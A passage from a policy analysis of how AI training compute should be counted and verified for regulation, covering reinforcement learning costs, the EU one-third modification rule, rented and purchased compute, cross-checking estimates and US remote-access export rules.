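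Research on small models suggests a more moderate split. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula for how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 per cent for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent for one with 680 million. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger, so this is weak evidence about how their developers should divide compute, and even weaker evidence about how they do.

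### Did tenfold growth continue?

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. Two pairs of models fit this estimate. OpenAI showed a chart in which o3 had ten times the training compute of o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch thinks the chart almost certainly showed reinforcement learning compute. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, which it had released about five months earlier.

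Reinforcement learning compute can't have kept growing tenfold every five months through 2026. Epoch AI estimates, based partly on an assumed increase over Grok 3, that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. If only a tenth of that went to reinforcement learning, three more tenfold increases would mean 24.6 billion hours for a model released in October 2026. Doing that in five months would take almost 7 million H100s. Cursor puts the capacity of Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres, at the equivalent of a million.

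Epoch AI had expected growth in reasoning training compute to slow once it caught up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on post-training for GPT-5, released in August 2025, but couldn't yet scale it up to the compute used for GPT-4.5. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that developers were still increasing their reinforcement learning compute in January 2026. The tenfold estimate therefore describes early 2025 fairly well, but not the period since. The current rate is unclear because the largest American developers rarely publish how they divide their training compute.

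### Counting one reinforcement learning step

Reinforcement learning compute is also easy to undercount, because most of the computation in a step may happen before the developer updates the model's weights. The model first writes several attempts at each problem in a batch, and a program or another model then scores every attempt. Microsoft used 64 problems per step for Phi-4-reasoning, with eight attempts at each.

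GRPO, a common method, compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem, then adjusts the parameters to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average, so the group provides no basis for adjusting the parameters. Developers may discard such groups and update the model on the rest.

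Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and updating the model on it takes six. If the developer uses a quarter of the generated tokens for updates, the cost for each parameter and generated token is:

generation = 2

updates = 6 × ¼ = 1.5

The total is 3.5, so a count of the updates alone misses 2 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 57 per cent. If the developer uses a fraction f of the tokens, the missing share is 2 ÷ (2 + 6f):

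| Generated tokens used for updates | Share missed by counting only updates |
|---|---|
| All | 25% |
| Half | 40% |
| A quarter | 57% |
| A tenth | 77% |

Scoring can add almost nothing or more than the update itself. Checking a number against the known answer to a mathematics problem is practically free. A reward model of the same size as the model in training adds two operations per parameter for every token it reads, and more if it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Some developers also run a frozen copy of the model to keep the new version from drifting too far. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts another two operations per parameter for this optional step. If the copy reads only the quarter of tokens used for updates, the full count is:

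| Operation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Generating attempts | 2 |
| Scoring all of them with a reward model | 2 |
| Running the frozen copy on a quarter | 0.5 |
| Updating on a quarter | 1.5 |
| Total | 6 |

The update is now only a quarter of the total. This total excludes reward model training, which the European rule exempts. Epoch AI notes that a developer might generate millions of responses to build a reward model. It also reports that OpenAI's researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so work on reward models and verifiers can matter a great deal to the finished model.

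Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, similarly divides compute between generating attempts, updating the model and scoring. He recommends that researchers publish this split alongside total FLOP, because two projects with the same total can use it very differently. For example, a larger model uses more compute per token, so the same total allows fewer attempts and updates. In compute disclosures, the split would also let readers see whether a developer had counted only the updates.

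### Why chip-hours and FLOP disagree

Chips generally do fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. A model writes each attempt one token at a time, and the chips fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every new token. In pre-training, the chips process whole texts at once, so they do much more arithmetic per fetch. Attempts also vary in length, and some chips may sit idle while the longest attempts finish.

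Suppose a developer uses equal chip time for pre-training and reinforcement learning, with 30 per cent utilisation in the first and 10 per cent in the second. Reinforcement learning then takes half the chip-hours but only 10 ÷ (30 + 10) = 25 per cent of the FLOP. This may explain some of the confusion about Grok 4. A slide at its launch seemed to show as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, but if xAI was measuring chip time, reinforcement learning's share of the FLOP was probably much lower.

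Numerical precision further complicates the conversion from chip-hours to FLOP. Nvidia generated attempts for Llama-Nemotron in an eight-bit format and updated the model in a 16-bit format. Its chips' peak speed is twice as high in the eight-bit format. Epoch AI used the 16-bit peak and 30 per cent utilisation to convert the 140,000 chip-hours into 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 10 per cent utilisation, the same hours would give 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

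Chip-hours are a better measure than FLOP of how much hardware the developer occupied. Reinforcement learning will count for less under a law with a threshold in FLOP than under one based on spending, even if both include every attempt.

### What the extra compute buys

A FLOP spent on reinforcement learning can improve a model much more than another FLOP of pre-training. The main example in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* is OpenAI's o1, which Epoch thinks OpenAI made by giving GPT-4o further training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and o1 scored 77 per cent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a school mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch estimates that the additional training probably used less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and argues that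 the same amount of extra pre-training would have barely changed the scores. It attributes the gain mainly to a new method rather than to more training compute.

The comparison has serious limits. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o or said how much compute its training took. In addition, the tests cover mathematics and science, where reinforcement learning works especially well because a program can often check the answer.

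Most importantly, o1 writes long reasoning before it answers, so the compared models differ in compute per answer as well as in training. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How well does RL scale?* that the longer reasoning contributed much more of the improvement than the training did. He roughly estimates that the first reasoning models took about 1.01 times as much compute to train as their base models, but that their headline results may have needed 30 times as much compute per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. It adds that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks that it couldn't do before, however long it worked on them. A fairer test of the training would give both models the same number of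 tokens per question.

R1-Zero is better evidence in one respect, because DeepSeek has disclosed its base model and how many chip-hours the training took. But R1-Zero also learned to write longer answers, so its large gain in mathematics doesn't separate the two effects either.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to do much less for general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos find a statistically significant improvement of only about 2 per cent once fine-tuning reaches 14.4 per cent of the original training compute. They recommend counting fine-tuning toward a legal threshold when it exceeds 15 per cent of that compute. That would be a poor rule for reinforcement learning because it would exclude R1-Zero's training, which took less than 4 per cent as many chip-hours as V3's.

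A simple sum of FLOP understates what reinforcement learning adds to a model's capability. Correcting for this would require giving reinforcement learning FLOP more weight than pre-training FLOP, and nobody has a reliable way to set that weight. A measure of development effort doesn't need one, because the developer had to perform every operation, however much it improved the model.

### Repeated updates and the one-third rule

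Developers often keep training a model after they release it. A model that took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP is below the European threshold, but six updates of 10^23 FLOP each would put it above the threshold, at 1.01 × 10^25. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, so the updates should be added together. Each new version gets its additional training before the provider deploys it, so the updates fit recital 111's reference to enhancements "prior to deployment", though a provider might dispute this.

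Different rules apply when a company modifies somebody else's model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if its changes used more than a third of the original's training compute. It then has to document only the modification, including the data used for it. If the original has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission.

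Modifiers often can't know or estimate how much compute the original model took, so their limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. This makes the rule stricter for modifiers of some models whose developers don't disclose training compute. If the original took 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knew this could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 without becoming a provider, ten times as much as one that didn't.

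If Cursor's figure refers to FLOP, Composer 2 would easily pass the one-third test, because Cursor's own training would have used three times as much compute as the base model, Kimi K2.5. The combined total would also exceed 10^25 FLOP if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is somewhat less than DeepSeek-V3 took. Nvidia's reinforcement learning for Llama-Nemotron, by contrast, used far less than a third of the compute for the Llama model.

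The European Commission justifies a relative limit by pointing out that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It expects a modification that reaches the limit to change the model significantly, and it acknowledges that few modifications may do so at present. But reinforcement learning can change a model significantly with much less compute. A fixed limit would miss different modifications. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have treated a modified model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

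The rule on modifications also doesn't explain how to add up a series of small ones. Suppose a company starts from an outside model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and makes four updates, each building on the last and using 2 × 10^24:

| Update | Latest update compared with the base | All updates compared with the base | Total compute behind the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 22% | 44% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
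| 3 | 22% | 67% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 22% | 89% | 1.7 × 10^25 |

The company becomes a provider with its second update if the updates count together, but never becomes one if each update is a separate modification. Counting them together fits the rule's purpose better, because the model has changed just as much whether the company trained it in one stage or four.

Even that reading leaves a gap after the first update. Training the model has now taken a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold for systemic risk. But the original provider's model was below the threshold, and the modifier hasn't used enough compute to become a provider. The one-third limit is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still decide that the modifier is responsible if the update significantly changed the model.

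When a developer updates a model repeatedly, the compute total for the latest version can also understate the developer's effort. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint. If the compute used to train that checkpoint is one unit, Cursor's own training used about 3 units for Composer 2 and 5.7 for Composer 2.5. Cursor used about 8.7 units across both models if it started again from Kimi, but if it continued from Composer 2, the 5.7 units may already include the earlier 3.

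### Compute used to answer questions

A model also uses compute every time it answers a question, and extra compute at that stage can substitute for training. The user or operator can let the model reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training compute this can save, starting from the most compute-efficient amount per answer:

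| Tasks | Increase in compute per answer | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Under the estimate for most tasks, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if it used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer. The smaller training run would be below the European and American thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for this inference compute when they calculate thresholds. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the EU AI Act, a revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging non-statutory code in September and found that none attaches any duty to inference compute. California and New York, which the survey didn't cover, also define frontier models by training compute.

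Whether the trade saves compute overall depends on how much people use the model. Suppose an answer from the model trained with 10^26 FLOP takes 10^14 FLOP, and the model trained with 10^24 needs 100 times as much per answer. The two would use the same total compute after about 10 billion answers:

(10^26 − 10^24) ÷ (10^16 − 10^14) = 10^10

If the less-trained model needed 1,000 times as much compute per answer, the two models' total compute, including training, would be equal after about a billion answers. A popular chatbot could soon give that many. Somebody who wants help with one dangerous task may need only a few answers, so the less-trained model would use far less compute overall.

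There is good reason to include the compute a model uses to answer questions in an assessment of its capability. The useful figure is the amount available per question, since the total across all customers mostly reflects the model's popularity. A reasoning model's test score means little unless the developer also states how much compute the model used per question. Regulators would find it harder to set a limit on this compute in advance, because the operator can raise the amount after release. With an open model, the operator may have no connection to the developer.

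The case for including compute used to serve customers in development effort is much weaker. If a million more people start using a chatbot, its operator needs more chips, but the developer has done no more work to create the model. Company figures from OpenAI and Anthropic also list serving customers as a separate expense. However, answers that the developer generates to improve a model, such as attempts in reinforcement learning, should be counted. They require the same arithmetic as answers to customers, but the developer used that compute to build the model.

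## Rented machines, bought outputs and the records that could check them

A rule about which calculations to count also has to specify which company counts them, because many developers train on other companies' chips. OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. It used Microsoft's data centres for training, research and serving customers. If developers counted only their own machines, OpenAI would have reported almost nothing for a year in which it spent about $5 billion on research and development compute. DeepSeek did not rent the servers for V3, so under the same rule V3 alone would appear to have taken more compute than all of OpenAI's work that year.

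The figure for research and development compute in Z.ai's share prospectus covers fees to outside providers. The company also owns and leases some equipment, but Epoch AI notes that the prospectus gives no separate figure for the company's own hardware used in research. Epoch thinks outside services supply most of Z.ai's core training, so the omission may be small. MiniMax uses only cloud services for this work, so its figure of the same kind is complete.

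In an invented example, three developers each use 100 units of compute:

| Developer | Counting owned chips | Counting outside fees | Counting all chips used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Owns 30 per cent | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Owns everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Only a count of compute used treats owned and rented machines alike, and the main laws count compute this way. The European guidelines start from the compute that contributed to a model, whoever owned the chips, and the laws in California and New York refer to computing power that a developer has used. Developers therefore can't avoid these laws by renting machines. Ownership distorts the count mostly in voluntary reports and financial documents, where companies choose what to include.

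### Four ways to use somebody else's compute

When a developer rents chips, it decides what they calculate and can work out the FLOP from its own records. The cloud provider knows how many chips it supplied and for how long, because it needs those figures to bill the developer.

Some cloud companies also offer managed platforms, where the customer supplies data and settings and the provider's software runs the training. The customer may never see a count of chip-hours. The difference between renting chips directly and using such a platform already matters in American legislation. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's brief on a bill about foreign access to American chips, warns that the Senate version covers companies when they rent bare chips but not when they train on a managed platform.

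A developer that buys a model's outputs knows how many tokens it received and what it paid, but only the seller knows the model's size and therefore how many FLOP the outputs required. Casper and colleagues propose letting the buyer estimate the compute from its market value, as accountants do for assets without a quoted price. They note that the cost of such a purchase is easy to audit even when the compute is unknown.

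A hypothetical purchase of $1 million shows how rough the result would be. Epoch AI considers a 50 per cent margin plausible for OpenAI's sales in 2024. If half the price pays for chips at $2 an hour, the seller used 250,000 chip-hours. For Nvidia H100 chips at 10 per cent utilisation, that gives:

250,000 × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.1 ≈ 8.9 × 10^22 FLOP

The estimate doubles if utilisation is 20 per cent and halves if it is 5 per cent. This makes little difference for a purchase of this size, because a developer would have to buy about $112 million of outputs to reach the European threshold from purchases alone.

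The method fails when the buyer hides its identity. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million of the disputed exchanges with Claude to MiniMax. Anthropic could measure the compute used to produce those answers, but the fraudulent accounts concealed who was asking. Whoever ran the accounts knew who the customer was but not how many FLOP the answers took.

When a developer contracts out part of the training, the contractor has the best records, but the developer can require it in the contract to report chip-hours and utilisation. The AI Act covers this arrangement because its definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it and puts it on the market under its own name. California's wording is less explicit. A company that orders and pays for a training run has probably "used" the computing power, but a developer could dispute this.

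It is similarly unclear whether computing power used by affiliates should be counted together. If one subsidiary pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and a sister company adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 exceeds California's threshold of 10^26, but neither company has used that much itself. The state's law combines affiliates' revenue, but its test for computing power refers only to the developer. Casper and colleagues avoid this gap by treating legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, though their definition would not cover companies that cooperate without a formal agreement.

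| Arrangement | Who knows the FLOP | European guidelines | California and New York | Whole-project count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | The developer, and the provider can confirm chip-hours | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Buying a model's outputs | The seller | Generation counted if the data isn't public | Not mentioned | Counted, with estimates allowed |
| Contracting out training | The contractor | Counted | Probably counted | Counted |
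| Splitting work among affiliates | Each affiliate, for its own part | Counted | Counted for the model, unclear for the developer | Counted |

### Chips in other countries

None of these rules subtracts compute because the chips are abroad. Location mainly affects who can check the records.

American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, which gives them a strong reason to rent computing power abroad. The best-documented supplier is Megaspeed International, based in Singapore. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says it provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. American authorities also suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which is separate from renting them out.

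IAPS cites reports that China could be remotely using computing power equal to 670,000 H100s, which would increase its access to advanced AI compute by about 60 per cent. If so, a count of chips inside China would miss 0.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 37 per cent, of the advanced AI compute Chinese companies can use. The figure is second-hand, and it covers all uses of the chips, so it doesn't show how much compute any developer used for training.

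### How carbon accounts treat leases and purchases

Companies that report greenhouse gas emissions have had to solve a similar problem. Most follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from things the company owns or controls, such as a bakery's gas ovens. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity and heat the company buys. Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, including those from growing the wheat for the bakery's flour.

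Emissions from leased equipment can fall in scope 1 or scope 3. Under the protocol's "operational control" approach, a bakery that runs a leased van reports the exhaust in scope 1. Under "financial control", the exhaust goes in scope 1 if the lease transfers most of the risks and rewards of ownership to the bakery, and otherwise in scope 3. The protocol's core standard requires scopes 1 and 2 but makes scope 3 optional, so a choice about leases can move emissions into a part of the accounts that the company needn't publish.

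Copying the scopes directly would be a mistake for compute. A cloud customer doesn't run the data centre, so it normally reports the emissions from cloud services in scope 3. On that model OpenAI's training in 2024 would be somebody else's direct compute, much as under an ownership rule. A better version would borrow the idea of control and apply it to the calculation instead of the building. Here is how an invented developer might report, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

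| Category | What it contains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Calculations the developer runs on its own chips (20) and rented chips (60) | 80 |
| Purchased | Training by a contractor (10) and generation of bought outputs (2) | 12 |
| Upstream | Training of the model that produced the bought outputs | Named, amount unknown |

The contractor and the seller would report the 12 purchased units as their own direct compute. To avoid counting those units twice, anyone calculating an industry total would add up only the direct lines, while a reader interested in this developer could use all three lines. Carbon accounting allows the same overlap, because one company's scope 3 emissions are normally another's scope 1.

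The line for purchased work would have to be compulsory. If it were optional, a developer could lower its published figure by hiring a contractor to do work it used to do itself.

### What two estimates can catch

A good boundary is of little use if nobody can check the reported number. Erben and colleagues want every provider to give both a parameter-based and a hardware-based estimate, and they would treat a more than tenfold gap between the two as evidence that the provider had broken the rules. Genuine estimates are much closer, differing by a factor of about 1.4 on average in their 23 comparisons and by at most about 2 in earlier work they cite.

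A tenfold gap between declared compute and a hardware-based estimate is a sensible standard for an accusation, but too high a bar for asking questions. A developer could train with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, understate its tokens and declare 9 × 10^24, just below the European threshold of 10^25. An honest hardware estimate would be only 3.3 times the declared figure. Since honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two, a regulator could reasonably ask the developer to explain the gap.

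The estimates are also not fully independent, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the tokens they process per second and the size of the model, and both of these determine the parameter-based figure too. If the developer in the example achieved 40 per cent utilisation, it could make the two estimates agree by claiming 12 per cent.

That claim would look odd, because Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20 to 60 per cent. But a developer that halved its declared tokens would have to claim 20 per cent, which is still within that range, and could hide a run of nearly 2 × 10^25 FLOP below the threshold.

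Electricity records could provide a third estimate. If a run's chips used 2 million kilowatt-hours and drew 0.7 kilowatts each on average, they ran for about 2.9 million chip-hours. Comparing that figure with the developer's reported chip time would reveal an understatement. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't rule out fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs. To confirm the figures directly, the regulator or somebody it trusts needs access to the hardware.

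### Models that perform too well

Erben and colleagues also suggest spot checks based on performance. Larger training runs generally produce better models, so a regulator can roughly estimate a model's compute from its test scores. A model that scores far above others with the same declared compute would deserve a closer look. The checks are aimed particularly at models that providers place clearly below the threshold, which would otherwise receive little attention.

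Epoch AI has tested this kind of calculation on models whose compute it knew. It hid each model's figure in turn and estimated it from test scores:

| Model | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

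The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5. The method would have raised a false alarm for Qwen-2.5, whose scores suggest it was above the European threshold when it was below. A gap of less than about five times is therefore weak evidence that a developer has hidden compute. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer.

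Distillation could also trigger the check. A student model trained on a strong teacher's answers may score well for its declared compute even though its developer has followed the rules. The check could therefore alert regulators to teacher compute that the European definition leaves out, but it can't show whether a high score comes from a teacher, a better training method or a false declaration.

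### What cloud providers can confirm

Cloud providers' records are much harder for a developer to falsify, because another company keeps them. Erben and colleagues write that a provider could tell a regulator the type of work and its size. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network, occupied for weeks, suggest a large training run. The regulator can bound the run's size by multiplying the chips' peak speed by the time they were occupied and an assumed utilisation. Data traffic between chips would allow a closer estimate.

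These records are most useful for checking developers that rent machines, whose computing a count of owned machines would miss. They are less useful for a company such as Google, which is both a model developer and a cloud provider. A developer trying to avoid scrutiny could also split its work among several providers, so that each would see only part of it.

For developers with their own chips, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators map large clusters using public announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images. They cite a revoked American order that required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 4,300 H100s for 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation, so a European map with the same cut-off would leave out most of the clusters capable of such a run.

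Another obstacle is that about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the AI Office can't simply order a foreign cloud company to open its records. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary scheme, in which a developer asks its provider for data as proof of compliance. This would be easy for honest developers. A developer with something to hide would decline, but the refusal could help a regulator choose whom to investigate.

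They also mention chips that log their own activity, though that technology isn't ready, and whistleblowers, whom European law already protects when they report breaches of the AI Act. Whistleblowers could help most with false classifications, since an employee may know that a run listed as an experiment went into the released model.

### Rules on identifying customers

The United States has been trying since 2021 to make cloud companies identify foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that American providers verify these customers' identities. *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, by Rapa and Evans, explains that the duties would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital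 Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists no later step.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries a significant volume of computing power. Data centres must investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. The rule also covers a subsidiary in a third country if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the listed countries.

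The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access to supercomputing is a major change of approach. Since 2009 the bureau had held that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was outside its export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Data centres already serving customers covered by the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

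The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. At 30 per cent utilisation, that many chips could do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is twice what DeepSeek used for V3 and a little below the European threshold.

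Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer's work over several connected sites. This rule and the ultimate-parent test are good models for stopping developers from splitting compute among sites or subsidiaries.

But the rule controls exports and doesn't require anyone to calculate the compute behind a model. It also applies only to customers from certain countries, so it creates no comparable record for an American or French developer.

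Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it was before a Senate committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). In June, two House members introduced a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Voluntary reports would be a poor basis for checking compute totals, because a missing report could mean either that nothing happened or that the provider chose not to report.

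### A total that matches the invoices

Invoices are better evidence for a company's total than for any single model. In an invented case, a developer's invoices show 20 million H100-hours in a year, and it declares one model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation, that training needs about 8.4 million hours:

(9 × 10^24) ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 3,600) ≈ 8.4 million

The other 11.6 million hours may have gone to experiments, to customers or to part of the training run that the developer left out. If all 20 million hours had gone to the model, its compute would have been 2.1 × 10^25. The invoices are therefore consistent with a model above or below the European threshold, so the regulator has to rely on how the developer classifies the work.

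If the developer had declared its total of 20 million hours, an auditor could check that figure by adding up the invoices. Every exemption makes this check harder. Erben and colleagues advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques, because chip records show how long a chip was busy but often can't separate jobs running on it at once. That advice is hard to reconcile with their own proposal to leave out reusable synthetic data, and it is also an argument against the Commission's longer list of exemptions.

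To report a total for research and development, a developer still has to exclude the compute that served customers. A total for all uses avoids this step, but it rises whenever a product becomes more popular.

The company total also doesn't show how much compute went into each model. A developer that used 50 × 10^25 FLOP in a year might have trained one model with 30 × 10^25 FLOP or ten models with 10^25 FLOP each. Publishing both kinds of figure doesn't solve the problem by itself. A regulator could catch an overstatement if the models' totals added up to more than the company's, but couldn't catch an understatement this way, because the missing compute would appear to be research.

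To check a model's figure, an auditor therefore has to examine how the developer classified the largest jobs in the company's total. An itemised report would give the auditor a starting point.

### How much developers publish

Few developers publish enough to make even the simple checks possible. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It marked only one figure, for Inflection-2, as coming directly from the developer's announcement. It sorted the 33 as follows:

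| Quality of the evidence | Models | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | Published parameters and tokens, or details of the chips and training time |
| Low precision | 14 | Test scores, reported costs or partial details |
| Speculative | 10 | Comparison with similar models and the developer's resources |

Epoch gave no number for eight of the ten speculative cases, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule them out.

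The list measures how much outsiders could learn, and regulators may know more. Providers above the European threshold must send the Commission an estimate but don't have to publish it. The most detailed public records come from developers whose final runs were well below the American threshold, such as DeepSeek and the Allen Institute. For the largest American companies, investor documents now reveal more about total spending on compute than technical reports do about the compute used for any one model.
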